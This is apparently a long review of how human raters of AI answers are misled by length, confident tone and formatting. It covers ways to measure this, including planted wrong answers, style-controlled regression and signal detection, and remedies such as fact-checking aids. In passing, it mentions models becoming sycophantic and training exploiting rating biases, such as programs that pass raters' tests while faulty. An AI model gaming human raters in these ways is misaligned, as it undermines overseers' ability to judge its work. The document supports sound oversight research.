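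Removing a feature seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two language models scored the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. Direct requests to add a feature averaged about 9.4, and requests to remove one averaged 8.0 and 8.4. A more elaborate procedure raised the scores for removal above 9. The models may have missed changes in meaning that an expert would notice. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Abdulhai and others in which a model changed writers' intended meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. Someone who knows the subject should therefore compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals before raters see any of them.

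Instructing or training a model to write differently makes it even harder to change one feature alone than editing its answers does. The cautious instruction that Hosking and colleagues used also produced many more refusals. Raters also tended to find answers in simple language less assertive, so the instructions about vocabulary did not fully separate its effect from that of tone. Wu and colleagues also report an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, although their standard benchmark scores did not fall. A higher or lower rating for a warm model could therefore reflect its tone, its errors or both.

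### Planted answers

A matched test can show that a cue changes ratings, but the change may be justified, for example when raters reward clarity. To find out whether a cue leads raters to accept errors, the organiser needs answers already known to be right or wrong.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that were deliberately flawed. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, judges sometimes preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Ordinary votes could not show this, because nobody would know which winning answers were false.

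The most reliable way to plant an error is to start with an answer that experts have verified and change one fact. In Answer A, the organiser could change "replace" to "join" and "lighter" to "heavier", and adjust the conclusion to match. The result is known to be wrong but has almost the same length and tone. If the organiser also writes a sure-sounding version of both the right and the wrong answer, there are four versions. Comparing their ratings can show whether a sure tone helps the right answer, the wrong one or both.

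Planted errors should resemble the mistakes that models make. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment passed its attention checks but still missed most errors in assertive answers, so catching an obvious flaw shows only that a rater is paying attention. Models can also make errors that an organiser would be unlikely to invent, such as faulty programs that pass all the tests a rater writes. Some of the planted answers should therefore contain real mistakes by the model under test, found through slow and thorough checking.

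Measuring a false positive rate precisely takes many verdicts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 percent, the organiser needs about 160 verdicts on wrong answers for each version. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent takes about 1,400. These figures assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same person are not, so the real numbers are higher. Filling a batch with wrong answers would reduce the total number of verdicts needed, but raters who notice many errors may become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work, which would make the measured rate too low.

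### Regression on existing votes

Comparison sites hold large numbers of votes in which nobody varied the cues on purpose. Analysts can estimate how strongly each cue is associated with winning by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for Chatbot Arena:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + … + γₛΔₛ)

- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A value of 0 gives 50 percent.
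- β_A and β_B are the strengths of the models that wrote the two answers. Without the style terms, this is the formula used earlier, with a model's strength in place of an answer's reward.
- Δ₁ is how much more of the first style feature answer A has than answer B, and Δ₂ to Δₛ are the same for the other features. A negative number means that B has more.
- γ₁ is the weight of the first feature, and so on for the rest. The analyst estimates the γs and βs together, choosing the values that best fit the votes.

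LMSYS measured the difference in length as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the measure so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation.

The weight for length was 0.249. If two equally strong models write answers that differ only in length, and one answer is one standard deviation longer, the longer answer would win a vote with probability σ(0.249) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or 0.56. If the shorter answer came from a model with a lead in strength of 0.2, it would win 55 percent of votes against an answer of equal length, but only 49 percent against the longer one.

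Correcting for length, headings, bold text and lists moved GPT-4o-mini from joint 6th to joint 11th in the overall ranking, and Claude 3 Opus from joint 16th to joint 10th.

The β terms separate a cue's effect from the skill of the models that use it. On compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers whose average sentence length was one standard deviation higher had 23.7 percent higher odds of winning, but only 2.3 percent higher odds after controlling for the model. The β terms cannot account for differences between answers by the same model. For instance, a model may write longer answers when it knows more.

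The effects of cues that occur together are also hard to separate, as in the analysis of compar:IA. When LMSYS added length to the formula, the weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031. If every long answer had lists and no short one did, no number of votes could separate the two effects. A matched test could, because the organiser can add a list without adding words.

A cue can also be part of what makes an answer good. LMSYS notes that on a reasoning question, explaining the steps may make an answer both longer and better. The weight for length then includes some of the explanation's effect on ratings, so correcting the ranking for length penalises models that explain their steps. For this reason, LMSYS called its analysis observational and planned randomised trials.

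Regression also gives little information about features that hardly vary. Hosking and colleagues used regression to predict quality scores from ten kinds of error, and the four rarest kinds, each occurring in less than 1 percent of answers, had no weight. Raters would presumably mind harmful or ungrammatical answers, but there were too few to measure how much.

Finally, the margins of error may be too narrow because the compar:IA data do not identify visitors. An analyst has to treat 50 votes from one person who prefers bold text as if they came from 50 people.

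### Sensitivity and criterion

A regression on votes can estimate which features are associated with winning, but not whether they make raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory can separate these two effects, using raters' judgments of planted answers known to be right or wrong.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of correctness. Right answers give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and in each group the impressions follow a bell curve of the same width. The rater says "correct" whenever the impression exceeds a certain level. Let H be the share of right answers that raters accept, and F the share of wrong ones, which is the false positive rate. Then:

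d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84 because 80 percent of the area under the curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. A share of one half gives 0, and smaller shares give negative numbers. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make. It is 0 for a rater who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The second, c, is the criterion, which is 0 when the rater is as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one, and negative when the rater leans towards accepting.

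In an invented test, raters judge the same planted answers in plain and in confident wording.

| Wording | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Confident | 0.88 | 0.45 | 1.30 | −0.52 |

For plain wording, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37, calculated from the unrounded values. Confident wording mainly makes raters more lenient. It barely changes d′ but moves c well below zero, which means raters tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before and accept more of both. If half of the answers are wrong, overall accuracy falls from 75 to 71.5 percent. An organiser who saw only this drop might conclude that confident wording makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

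The size of the test determines which changes the organiser can detect. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers for each wording, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 for c and 0.28 for d′. The 0.37 change in c is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.07 change in d′ is far too small to detect, and the true loss of sensitivity could be several times as large.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment on reasoning traces, the acceptance rates give a d′ of 0.16 and a c of −0.18 for people who saw only the answer, and a d′ of 0.57 and a c of −0.39 for people who also saw the full trace. The trace seems to have made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones and readier to accept answers in general, but the experiment was so small that the gain in sensitivity could be chance.

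Calculating d′ for each rater is better than calculating it from pooled verdicts, because pooling a strict rater with a lenient one makes both look less discerning. Suppose one rater accepts 60 percent of right answers and 11 percent of wrong ones, while another accepts 95 and 56 percent. Each has a d′ of about 1.5, but their combined verdicts give only 1.2. Each rater has to judge enough answers to make it unlikely that they accept none of the wrong ones or all of the right ones, since z has no finite value in those cases.

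### A cue's link to ratings and its link to the truth

In the planted test, confident wording appears equally often in right and wrong answers, so it should not affect the verdicts. In ordinary answers, a confident tone may be some evidence of correctness. To find out how much it should affect ratings there, the organiser has to check a random sample of ordinary answers for correctness, then compare how strongly the tone predicts correctness with how strongly it predicts ratings. This comparison is the lens model applied to a single cue, and the difference measures how far raters misjudge that cue.

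Suppose raters accept 75 percent of the confident-sounding answers in a sample and 45 percent of the hedged ones. Experts check every answer and find that 62 percent of the confident ones and 54 percent of the hedged ones are right. The acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points but the accuracy rates by only 8, so 22 points of tone's influence on acceptance are unwarranted.

A gap can also mean that raters give a cue too little weight, as Hosking and colleagues' paid raters seem to have done with complex language.

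Pairwise votes are harder to interpret this way. If the longer answer is right in 54 percent of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, raters who can judge only length do best by always choosing the longer one. Their votes would favour length in 100 percent of pairs, even though they behaved sensibly. The gap between 54 and 100 percent still shows that such votes are poor evidence of correctness, but not that the raters were careless. Asking raters how likely each answer is to be right avoids this problem, because a sensible rater would give the longer answer a 54 percent chance.

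Researchers sometimes use benchmarks as the measure of truth. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of automated judges and results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of more concrete tests. This is a reason for caution about automated judges, but compar:IA's fairly good agreement with a broad index of ability suggests that people's votes can behave differently.

If the people who supply the reference labels use the same shortcuts as the raters, the measured gap shrinks or vanishes. In the invented test, raters accept 45 of 100 wrong answers in confident wording and 30 of 100 in plain wording. Suppose the organiser relies on checkers to identify the wrong answers, and they miss 20 of the confident errors and 5 of the plain ones, all of which the raters also miss. The checkers then label 80 confident answers as wrong, and raters accept 25 of them, or 31 percent.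 They label 95 plain answers as wrong, and raters accept 25 of those, or 26 percent. The measured difference is about 5 points, while the true difference is 15.

More time helps the checkers only if they use it to consult something other than the answer, such as a textbook, a calculation or a full set of tests for a program. Checkers who only reread Answer B may find it as convincing as the raters did. Counting words and phrases is no substitute for checking against outside sources. Wu and colleagues note that a count of flattering phrases measures only the surface of an answer. To find out whether the model was sycophantic, someone has to compare what it endorsed with what the situation warranted.

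### Cues that nobody listed

Matched tests and regressions cover only the cues an organiser has thought of, and that list tends to grow. Chatbot Arena first corrected for four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds, on the suspicion that style went beyond layout.

Software can search the ratings for cues. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, represented each answer as a list of numbers and trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two answers with about four features out of 32. A language model named each feature from examples, and another model checked whether the name fitted new examples. The researchers then measured how each feature was related to winning, holding length constant. Across seven datasets, the features captured on average 67 percent of a full reward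 model's improvement over guessing.

A list of features made for one site may not suit another. On Reddit, definite and unqualified answers won about 8 percentage points more often. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, answers that asserted definite opinions instead of staying neutral won about 8 points less often. On Chatbot Arena, refusing the request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest change the researchers list for that site.

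But the method is weakest on questions with objectively correct answers, where misjudgment matters most. Movva and colleagues left these questions out, partly because their numerical representation probably doesn't encode whether an answer is right. They also note that the features may not cause the votes. And the features they named miss about a third of what a reward model can learn from the same ratings.

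*UNMASK* (2026) describes another automated search, applied to a six-part benchmark of human preferences. Without any hints, it found mostly familiar cues, including length, formatting and apologetic refusals. This supports the view that a fairly short list covers the main cues. But in one of the six parts, none of 95 candidate features passed the statistical tests. That part may have contained no surface cues, or only cues that the search's vocabulary could not express.

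Correcting for known cues in advance makes most sense when people only want to rank existing models, because the answers are already written and a correction for length cannot change them. During training, however, the model adapts to whatever the corrected reward still favours. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting a single bias redirects training pressure towards others. For example, a developer who penalises length might get shorter answers that sound more confident.

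Zhang and colleagues describe a correction with this sort of side effect, though in a reward model. Other researchers had retrained the model to reduce several biases other than formatting. Its preference for bold text in matched pairs fell from 95.5 to 77.5 percent, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent.

A reward model can learn a cue from very few ratings. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a training set, and the reward model trained on the rest picked the version of an answer with a list 51 percent of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. These pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, and the figure rose to 77.5 percent. An organiser who looks at averages could easily miss a cue that affects so few ratings.

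Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, argue that developers do not need a list. They assume that hidden factors produce each answer, and that some reflect what people intend to reward while others are only accidentally associated with it. They prove that a method can recover the intended factors from the data under these assumptions, even when nobody has a measure of the accidental ones. Their method also made reward models more robust in experiments on synthetic and real data. However, the guarantee depends on the assumptions and concerns what people intend to reward. A rater who sincerely believes that humid air is heavier intends to reward Answer B, so the method would probably preserve that mistake.

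Planted answers partly avoid the dispute, because organisers can measure raters' false positive rate without knowing which cue is at work. If raters accept 30 percent of a model's wrong answers before training and 45 percent of comparable ones afterwards, the model's errors have become harder for them to catch, even if the organiser can't say why. The wrong answers have to come from the trained model, because a fixed set written beforehand contains only the kinds of error someone had already thought of.

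## How to set up rating so that shortcuts matter less

Once tests show that raters reward a cue such as length or a confident tone, the organiser can change what raters see, what they have to answer, how they are paid and what help they get. Researchers have tried few of these changes on people rating AI answers, and most of the changes take extra time or introduce new errors. The best result so far comes from a fact-checking assistant that shows raters its sources and hides its verdict, but the benefit disappeared once raters had more practice.

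### Letting raters say they cannot tell

A rater who doesn't know whether humid air is heavier than dry air, but has to choose, will probably go by cues. A "cannot tell" button reduces reliance on all of these cues because the rater no longer has to guess. But people may rarely use it after reading a fluent AI answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that people seldom describe online. In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44 percent of the questions, while those who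 could consult it declined 3 percent. Among people who earned nothing extra for being right, accuracy was 27.5 percent without the AI and 9.2 percent with it. Average confidence, measured in one experiment on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

Three of the experiments also tested payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the experiment in which people could choose whether to consult the AI and were reminded of the payment rule at every question. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

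| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment for accuracy | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Across the three experiments, payment raised accuracy with the AI to between 14 and 17 percent, recovering 5 to 7 of the 17 to 20 percentage points lost. Under the payment rule, the people in the last row lost about 6 cents per question on average, and they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

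These participants were answering questions, not rating answers, so applying the results to raters takes some extrapolation. The closest match is the final experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in a rating task. Without payment, people declined 35 percent of questions when they saw no AI answer and 1 percent when they saw one. But the researchers had deliberately made the AI unreliable. If an AI is usually right, it is sensible to decline less often because of its answer.

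Organisers who pay for accuracy also need a payment rule suited to verdicts, where raters choose "correct", "incorrect" or "cannot tell". Suppose a right verdict earns r, a wrong one costs w and "cannot tell" earns nothing. A rater who thinks a verdict has probability p of being right expects to gain pr − (1 − p)w, which is positive only if p exceeds w / (r + w). If the reward and penalty are equal, this threshold is 0.5. Declining can then be worthwhile on a question with many possible answers, but not in a verdict task, because either "correct" or "incorrect" always has at least a 0.5 chance of being right. To make "cannot tell" pay better for raters who are less than 75 percent sure, the organiser has to set the penalty at three times the reward, perhaps by taking it out of a bonus. Raters whom a fluent answer has made overconfident will still seldom choose "cannot tell".

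The organiser then has to decide what to do with the "cannot tell" verdicts. Discarding them leaves only the verdicts of people who felt sure, and on the humid-air question most of those people may share the common belief. It is safer to send the answer to someone with more time or knowledge.

Pairwise comparisons need a similar option for pairs in which both answers are bad. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people compare language models' replies in role-played social situations and let them mark both replies as good or both as poor. With this option, a rater who knows that both answers are wrong doesn't have to pick a winner.

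Raters could also give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Under time pressure, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment accepted fewer of the AI's errors if they had decided first. Deciding first takes longer, and it can make agreement a stronger cue, because a rater who has just written "heavier" has a new reason to like Answer B.

### Pay, time and the choice of raters

In their experiment on emissions figures, Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10 percent. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how many wrong figures people accepted. The bonus was small and most people could expect not to win it, so a larger or more attainable one might have worked. But the researchers suspect that participants were already doing their best, and the errors people missed fit this explanation.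 Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with mistyped digits but only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions, and a bonus doesn't teach those rules.

Paying raters for accuracy requires answers whose correctness the organiser already knows, such as planted ones. Paying them for agreeing with one another is easier but can backfire. Suppose a misleading cue leaves each rater with a 40 percent chance of choosing the right one of two answers. Raters who choose the wrong answer will then agree with a randomly picked colleague 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who choose the right one, so they will earn 50 percent more on average.

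The evidence for giving raters more time is indirect. In Beck and colleagues' data, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). After controlling for factors such as age and attitudes to AI, the researchers found that people who took longer accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Since participants chose their own pace, this doesn't show what a longer time limit would do. Paying raters by the hour instead of by the answer should at least stop rewarding haste, but this is untested.

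The choice of raters seems to matter more than the bonus did. A week before the task, 1,230 participants completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so hiring only sceptics would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Recording raters' attitudes and including sceptics in each group seems more sensible.

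Raters who did not ask the question are probably better at judging answers about a user's own conduct. They should judge as outsiders rather than imagine themselves in the user's place, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments favoured replies that endorsed them even when they only imagined that a quarrel was theirs. When outsiders are likely to share the user's mistake, raters need to know the subject or have access to a source.

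### Rating claim by claim

An organiser can ask raters to judge each claim instead of the whole answer. Raters then can't credit an answer just for being long or giving many reasons. They also have to judge truth on first reading, and people who did so in the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed were much less prone to believe repeated statements later.

Neither argument comes from a test of claim-by-claim rating. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check one sentence at a time, mainly because the correct verdict was easier to establish for a sentence than for a whole response. They did not compare this method with rating whole responses.

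The main drawback of checking each claim is the time it takes. Checking the 12 claims in the earlier example took 9 minutes. An organiser can divide them among three raters, who each need 3 minutes plus time to read the context, or have raters check a few random claims from each answer. If raters check 4 random claims in each of 100 answers and find that 20 of the 400 are false, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a standard error of about 1 point. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because errors in the same answer tend to occur together. The estimate is still precise enough to distinguish models whose error rates differ by several points. Sampling doesn't identify all the answers that contain errors, so it suits ranking models better than training them.

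Splitting an answer into claims can also hide its main fault. Answer B is right that moisture gathers close to the ground as dew and fog, and that muggy air feels thick, but it gets the question wrong. A rater who averages over all its claims could still give it a respectable score. Raters should therefore judge the claim that answers the question separately. They should also see the surrounding text, because some errors are in how one claim leads to the next.

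### Scoring criteria separately

Scoring accuracy, completeness and style separately should, in principle, keep a pleasant style from raising the accuracy score. But Hosking and colleagues found that raters have trouble keeping criteria apart. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detailed checklist works better than a simple choice between two answers.

Researchers had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a contract. They varied the instructions so that the answers would be excellent, good or intermediate. Then 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged the answers. On some tasks, a lawyer scored each answer against a checklist that other legal experts had written for that task. On the others, the lawyer chose between two answers.

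The pairwise choices favoured the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for the checklist scores. A pairwise choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a checklist took 4.7. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so the checklists often missed the differences that the researchers had built in.

But the better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker answers to reverse which one was longer and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about 66 percent of the pairwise method's advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the advantage would fall from 16.9 points to fewer than 6, a success rate of about 56 percent, which is hardly better than the checklists. This comparison is rough, because length may have helped the checklist scores too, and it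 may be unfair to the lawyers, since a thorough legal answer often has to be longer.

The experiment does not support the idea that a checklist automatically improves rating. It also can't show which method catches false statements better, because the answers were designed to differ in qualities such as depth and precision, and nobody established which ones contained errors. A checklist still has the practical advantage of recording why an answer scored badly, which a vote does not.

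### Requiring a written reason

Requiring raters to write reasons might make them look past length and layout to the content. In *Social Arena*, the most encouraging example, raters had to write a reason for every judgment. They could not give vague reasons such as "clearer" or "more thorough" and were asked to cite specific content from the replies. They also judged nine aspects of each pair separately, such as how well each reply had understood the characters' emotions. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on recruiting and training the raters. The longer reply won only 51.05 percent of comparisons, about what chance would produce.

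The result can't be credited to the written reasons, because no group rated the same replies without giving reasons. The replies were also short pieces of role-play, so their length was less likely to impress raters, and the raters had training and regular quality checks.

Requiring written reasons for only one verdict can also backfire, as Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests. Participants who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work seems to have made them more inclined to accept figures without making them worse at telling right from wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, as it often is in training data, the organiser should ask for the same amount of work whichever verdict the rater gives.

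Asking raters for reasons based on the text itself may add little. "It explains that water has weight" is a specific reason to prefer Answer B, but a rater can give it without checking the answer. Asking raters to link to an outside source seems more promising, but it brings back all the work of checking.

### Help from a fact-checking assistant

An AI assistant can reduce that work by finding the sources. Jain and colleagues built one that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. They then showed different groups of raters different parts of its output.

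The researchers focused on 280 sentences, taken from answers by Google's Gemini models, that the assistant had been unsure about. The assistant was right on 60.5 percent of them, and raters working alone were right on 69.3 percent. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations were right on 73.3 percent, and this was the only display that significantly improved accuracy overall.

Showing raters the assistant's verdict with its reasoning or a confidence level helped when the assistant was right and hurt when it was wrong. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored 84 to 86 percent on the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided raters. On the sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, as did raters who saw only the verdict and a confidence level. Raters who saw the verdict alone did not do significantly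 worse. Search results without the quotations made no detectable difference in either case. Raters who saw only the quotations scored 79.3 percent where the assistant was right and 64 percent where it was wrong, slightly above the 61.5 percent that unaided raters scored on the misjudged sentences.

One likely reason is that a quotation from a web page adds information from outside the answer, while the assistant's reasoning is another fluent explanation that the rater has to judge. A page that contradicts a sentence in the answer can help the rater even if the assistant misread the page.

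In a later round with raters from the same pool, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full display, with verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were without help. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, which the researchers attribute to practice. An organiser who adopts an assistant should therefore keep testing it against an unaided group.

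Jain and colleagues also used the assistant to decide which sentences people needed to check. The assistant alone was right on 87.7 percent of the full set. The researchers then kept its verdict wherever its confidence was above 62 percent and used the majority vote of human raters for the other 15 percent of sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3 percent with unaided raters and 91.3 percent with raters who saw the quotations. The researchers chose the threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

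The overall figure doesn't show how many errors went unchecked to achieve this saving. The published percentages imply that the assistant was wrong on roughly 125 of the sentences it was confident about, and under this arrangement no person checked them. These made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Randomly checking some of the confident verdicts would show whether such errors were becoming more common.

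A critique model helps in a different way, by pointing out possible faults in an answer. McAleese and others described an early example, CriticGPT, in 2024. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critique models that report more of the real faults also tend to report more false ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a model reports faults in 16 of those and in 16 of the right ones. A rater who believes every report will reject as many right answers as wrong ones.

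### Arguments for both sides

If one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not they are true, adding an opposing explanation might counteract this. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

The effect seemed to depend on what people already knew. When participants thought they could solve a problem with more time, they judged the AI's answer correctly 64 percent of the time with arguments for both sides and 47.4 percent with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did worse with the arguments (61.5 percent) than without them (80 percent). These subgroups are even smaller, so this is only a hint that arguing both sides can make people who were right doubt themselves.

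Jain and colleagues tried something similar with sentences from AI answers. Raters saw two outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. They did no better or worse than raters without help, whether the assistant's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored both arguments, or two equally polished arguments may cancel out. On the humid-air question, the case against Answer A would look much like Answer B, so a rater who didn't know the fact about gas volumes would gain nothing from reading it.

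The style of the advice may matter as well. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true. After a first guess, they could ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. One style led the reader through the reasoning step by step, another asked questions about missing evidence, and one was deliberately misleading. Accuracy rose most with step-by-step reasoning and with a direct statement of the key evidence. It rose modestly even with the misleading style, perhaps because advice that seemed suspicious made people examine the claim more carefully.

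This study was exploratory. Each style had its own five claims, so a difference between two styles may come from the claims instead. Participants also learned after every claim whether they had been right, and the researchers wrote the advice using evidence they knew to be decisive, which an organiser doesn't have for a new answer. Still, the style people liked best, which added plausible but tangential context, was not the one that helped them most, so an organiser should not choose a form of help by asking raters which they prefer.

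### Hiding the cues

The organiser can also remove a cue before raters see the answers. Layout is the easiest cue to remove, because a site can show every answer as plain text. SciArena did this, but it differs from Search Arena in too many other ways for a comparison to show what effect plain text had. Plain text also makes a long answer harder to follow and, as the compar:IA votes suggested, may remove some information about quality.

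Length is harder to remove without changing the content. Cutting a packing list for Iceland from fifteen items to four makes it a worse answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research by Bu and others (2025), which found that balancing answer lengths in the training data made a reward model depend less on length but also made it worse at predicting people's preferences. Its failure rate more than doubled on requests where people had favoured the longer answer. These results concern reward models, but they show what can go wrong when a correction treats all length as padding.

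A less drastic method is to ask each model for a short and a long version of its answer. Half of the raters then compare the first model's short version with the second model's long one, and the other half see the reverse. If length adds the same advantage in both cases, it cancels out in the comparison between the models. This doubles the number of answers to generate, and the models may write less well at a requested length than at their usual one. Yang and colleagues' reversed pairs use the same principle, but to measure the effect of length.

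The same approach works for position. In *Social Arena*, the reply labelled B won 43.6 percent of votes and the reply labelled A won 39.2 percent, with ties making up the rest. Swapping the labels for half of the raters stops this bias from favouring one model, although it remains in the individual votes. Organisers who train a model on those votes need votes on each pair in both orders. On sites that show answers as the models produce them, holding back the faster answer until both are ready would hide differences in speed but make visitors wait longer.

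Of all the cues, organisers should be most reluctant to hide how confident an answer sounds, because some hedges are informative. Deleting "I think" from every answer would remove a warning when the model is more likely to be wrong. Organisers would do better to match the wording to the model's own probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that this helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate.

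### Warning raters about a cue

Warnings are easy to add, but there is little sign that they work. General warnings made no reliable difference in the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the assistant's material could mislead, and some displays still caused over-reliance. Every assisted group received warnings, so the experiment can't show whether over-reliance would have been worse without them.

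Seeing errors may not make people more careful either. Beck and colleagues first showed half of their participants three wrong figures in a row and the other half three correct ones. The two groups handled the remaining figures about equally well.

Raters can act on a specific warning, such as "longer answers in this set are no more likely to be right", but it may also make them mark down long answers that are right. To check for this, an organiser can give the warning to a random half of the raters and compare the two groups' sensitivity and criterion on planted answers.

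### Remedies and the evidence for them

In the table, "plausible only" means that the case for a remedy rests on reasoning, on studies of something else or on a study with no comparison group.

| Cue or problem | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from any cue | Offer "cannot tell" | Weak. People who had access to an AI's answer rarely declined, though they were answering questions, not rating |
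| Guessing from any cue | Pay for accuracy | Mixed. Payment recovered part of the loss in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, and a bonus had no effect in Beck and colleagues' |
| Too little time to check | Allow more time and pay by the hour | Plausible only |
| Any cue that hides a factual error | Show search results and quotations without a verdict | Moderate. One randomised study found a benefit, which disappeared in a later round |
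| Any cue that hides a factual error | Have people check only what the AI is unsure about | Moderate. It raised accuracy in one study, but most of the remaining errors went unseen |
| A persuasive one-sided explanation | Show arguments for both sides | Weak and conflicting |
| Length and number of reasons | Rate claim by claim | Plausible only |
| An overall impression that affects every score | Score criteria separately | Weak. Checklists did worse than pairwise choices in one study, but length may explain most of the gap |
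| Length and layout | Require a written reason for every verdict | Plausible only |
| Length | Compare short and long versions both ways round | Plausible only |
| Layout | Show plain text | Plausible only |
| A sure tone | Match the wording to the model's own confidence | Weak. One reanalysis of existing ratings |
| Agreement with the rater | Use raters who did not ask the question | Plausible only, and no help with shared misconceptions |
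| Speed of reply | Show both answers at the same moment | Plausible only |
| Position | Swap the order for half of the raters | Sound by design for ranking models, but single votes keep the error |
| Ease of reading and repetition | Give a general warning | No reliable effect |
| Any single cue | Give a warning that names the cue | Plausible only |
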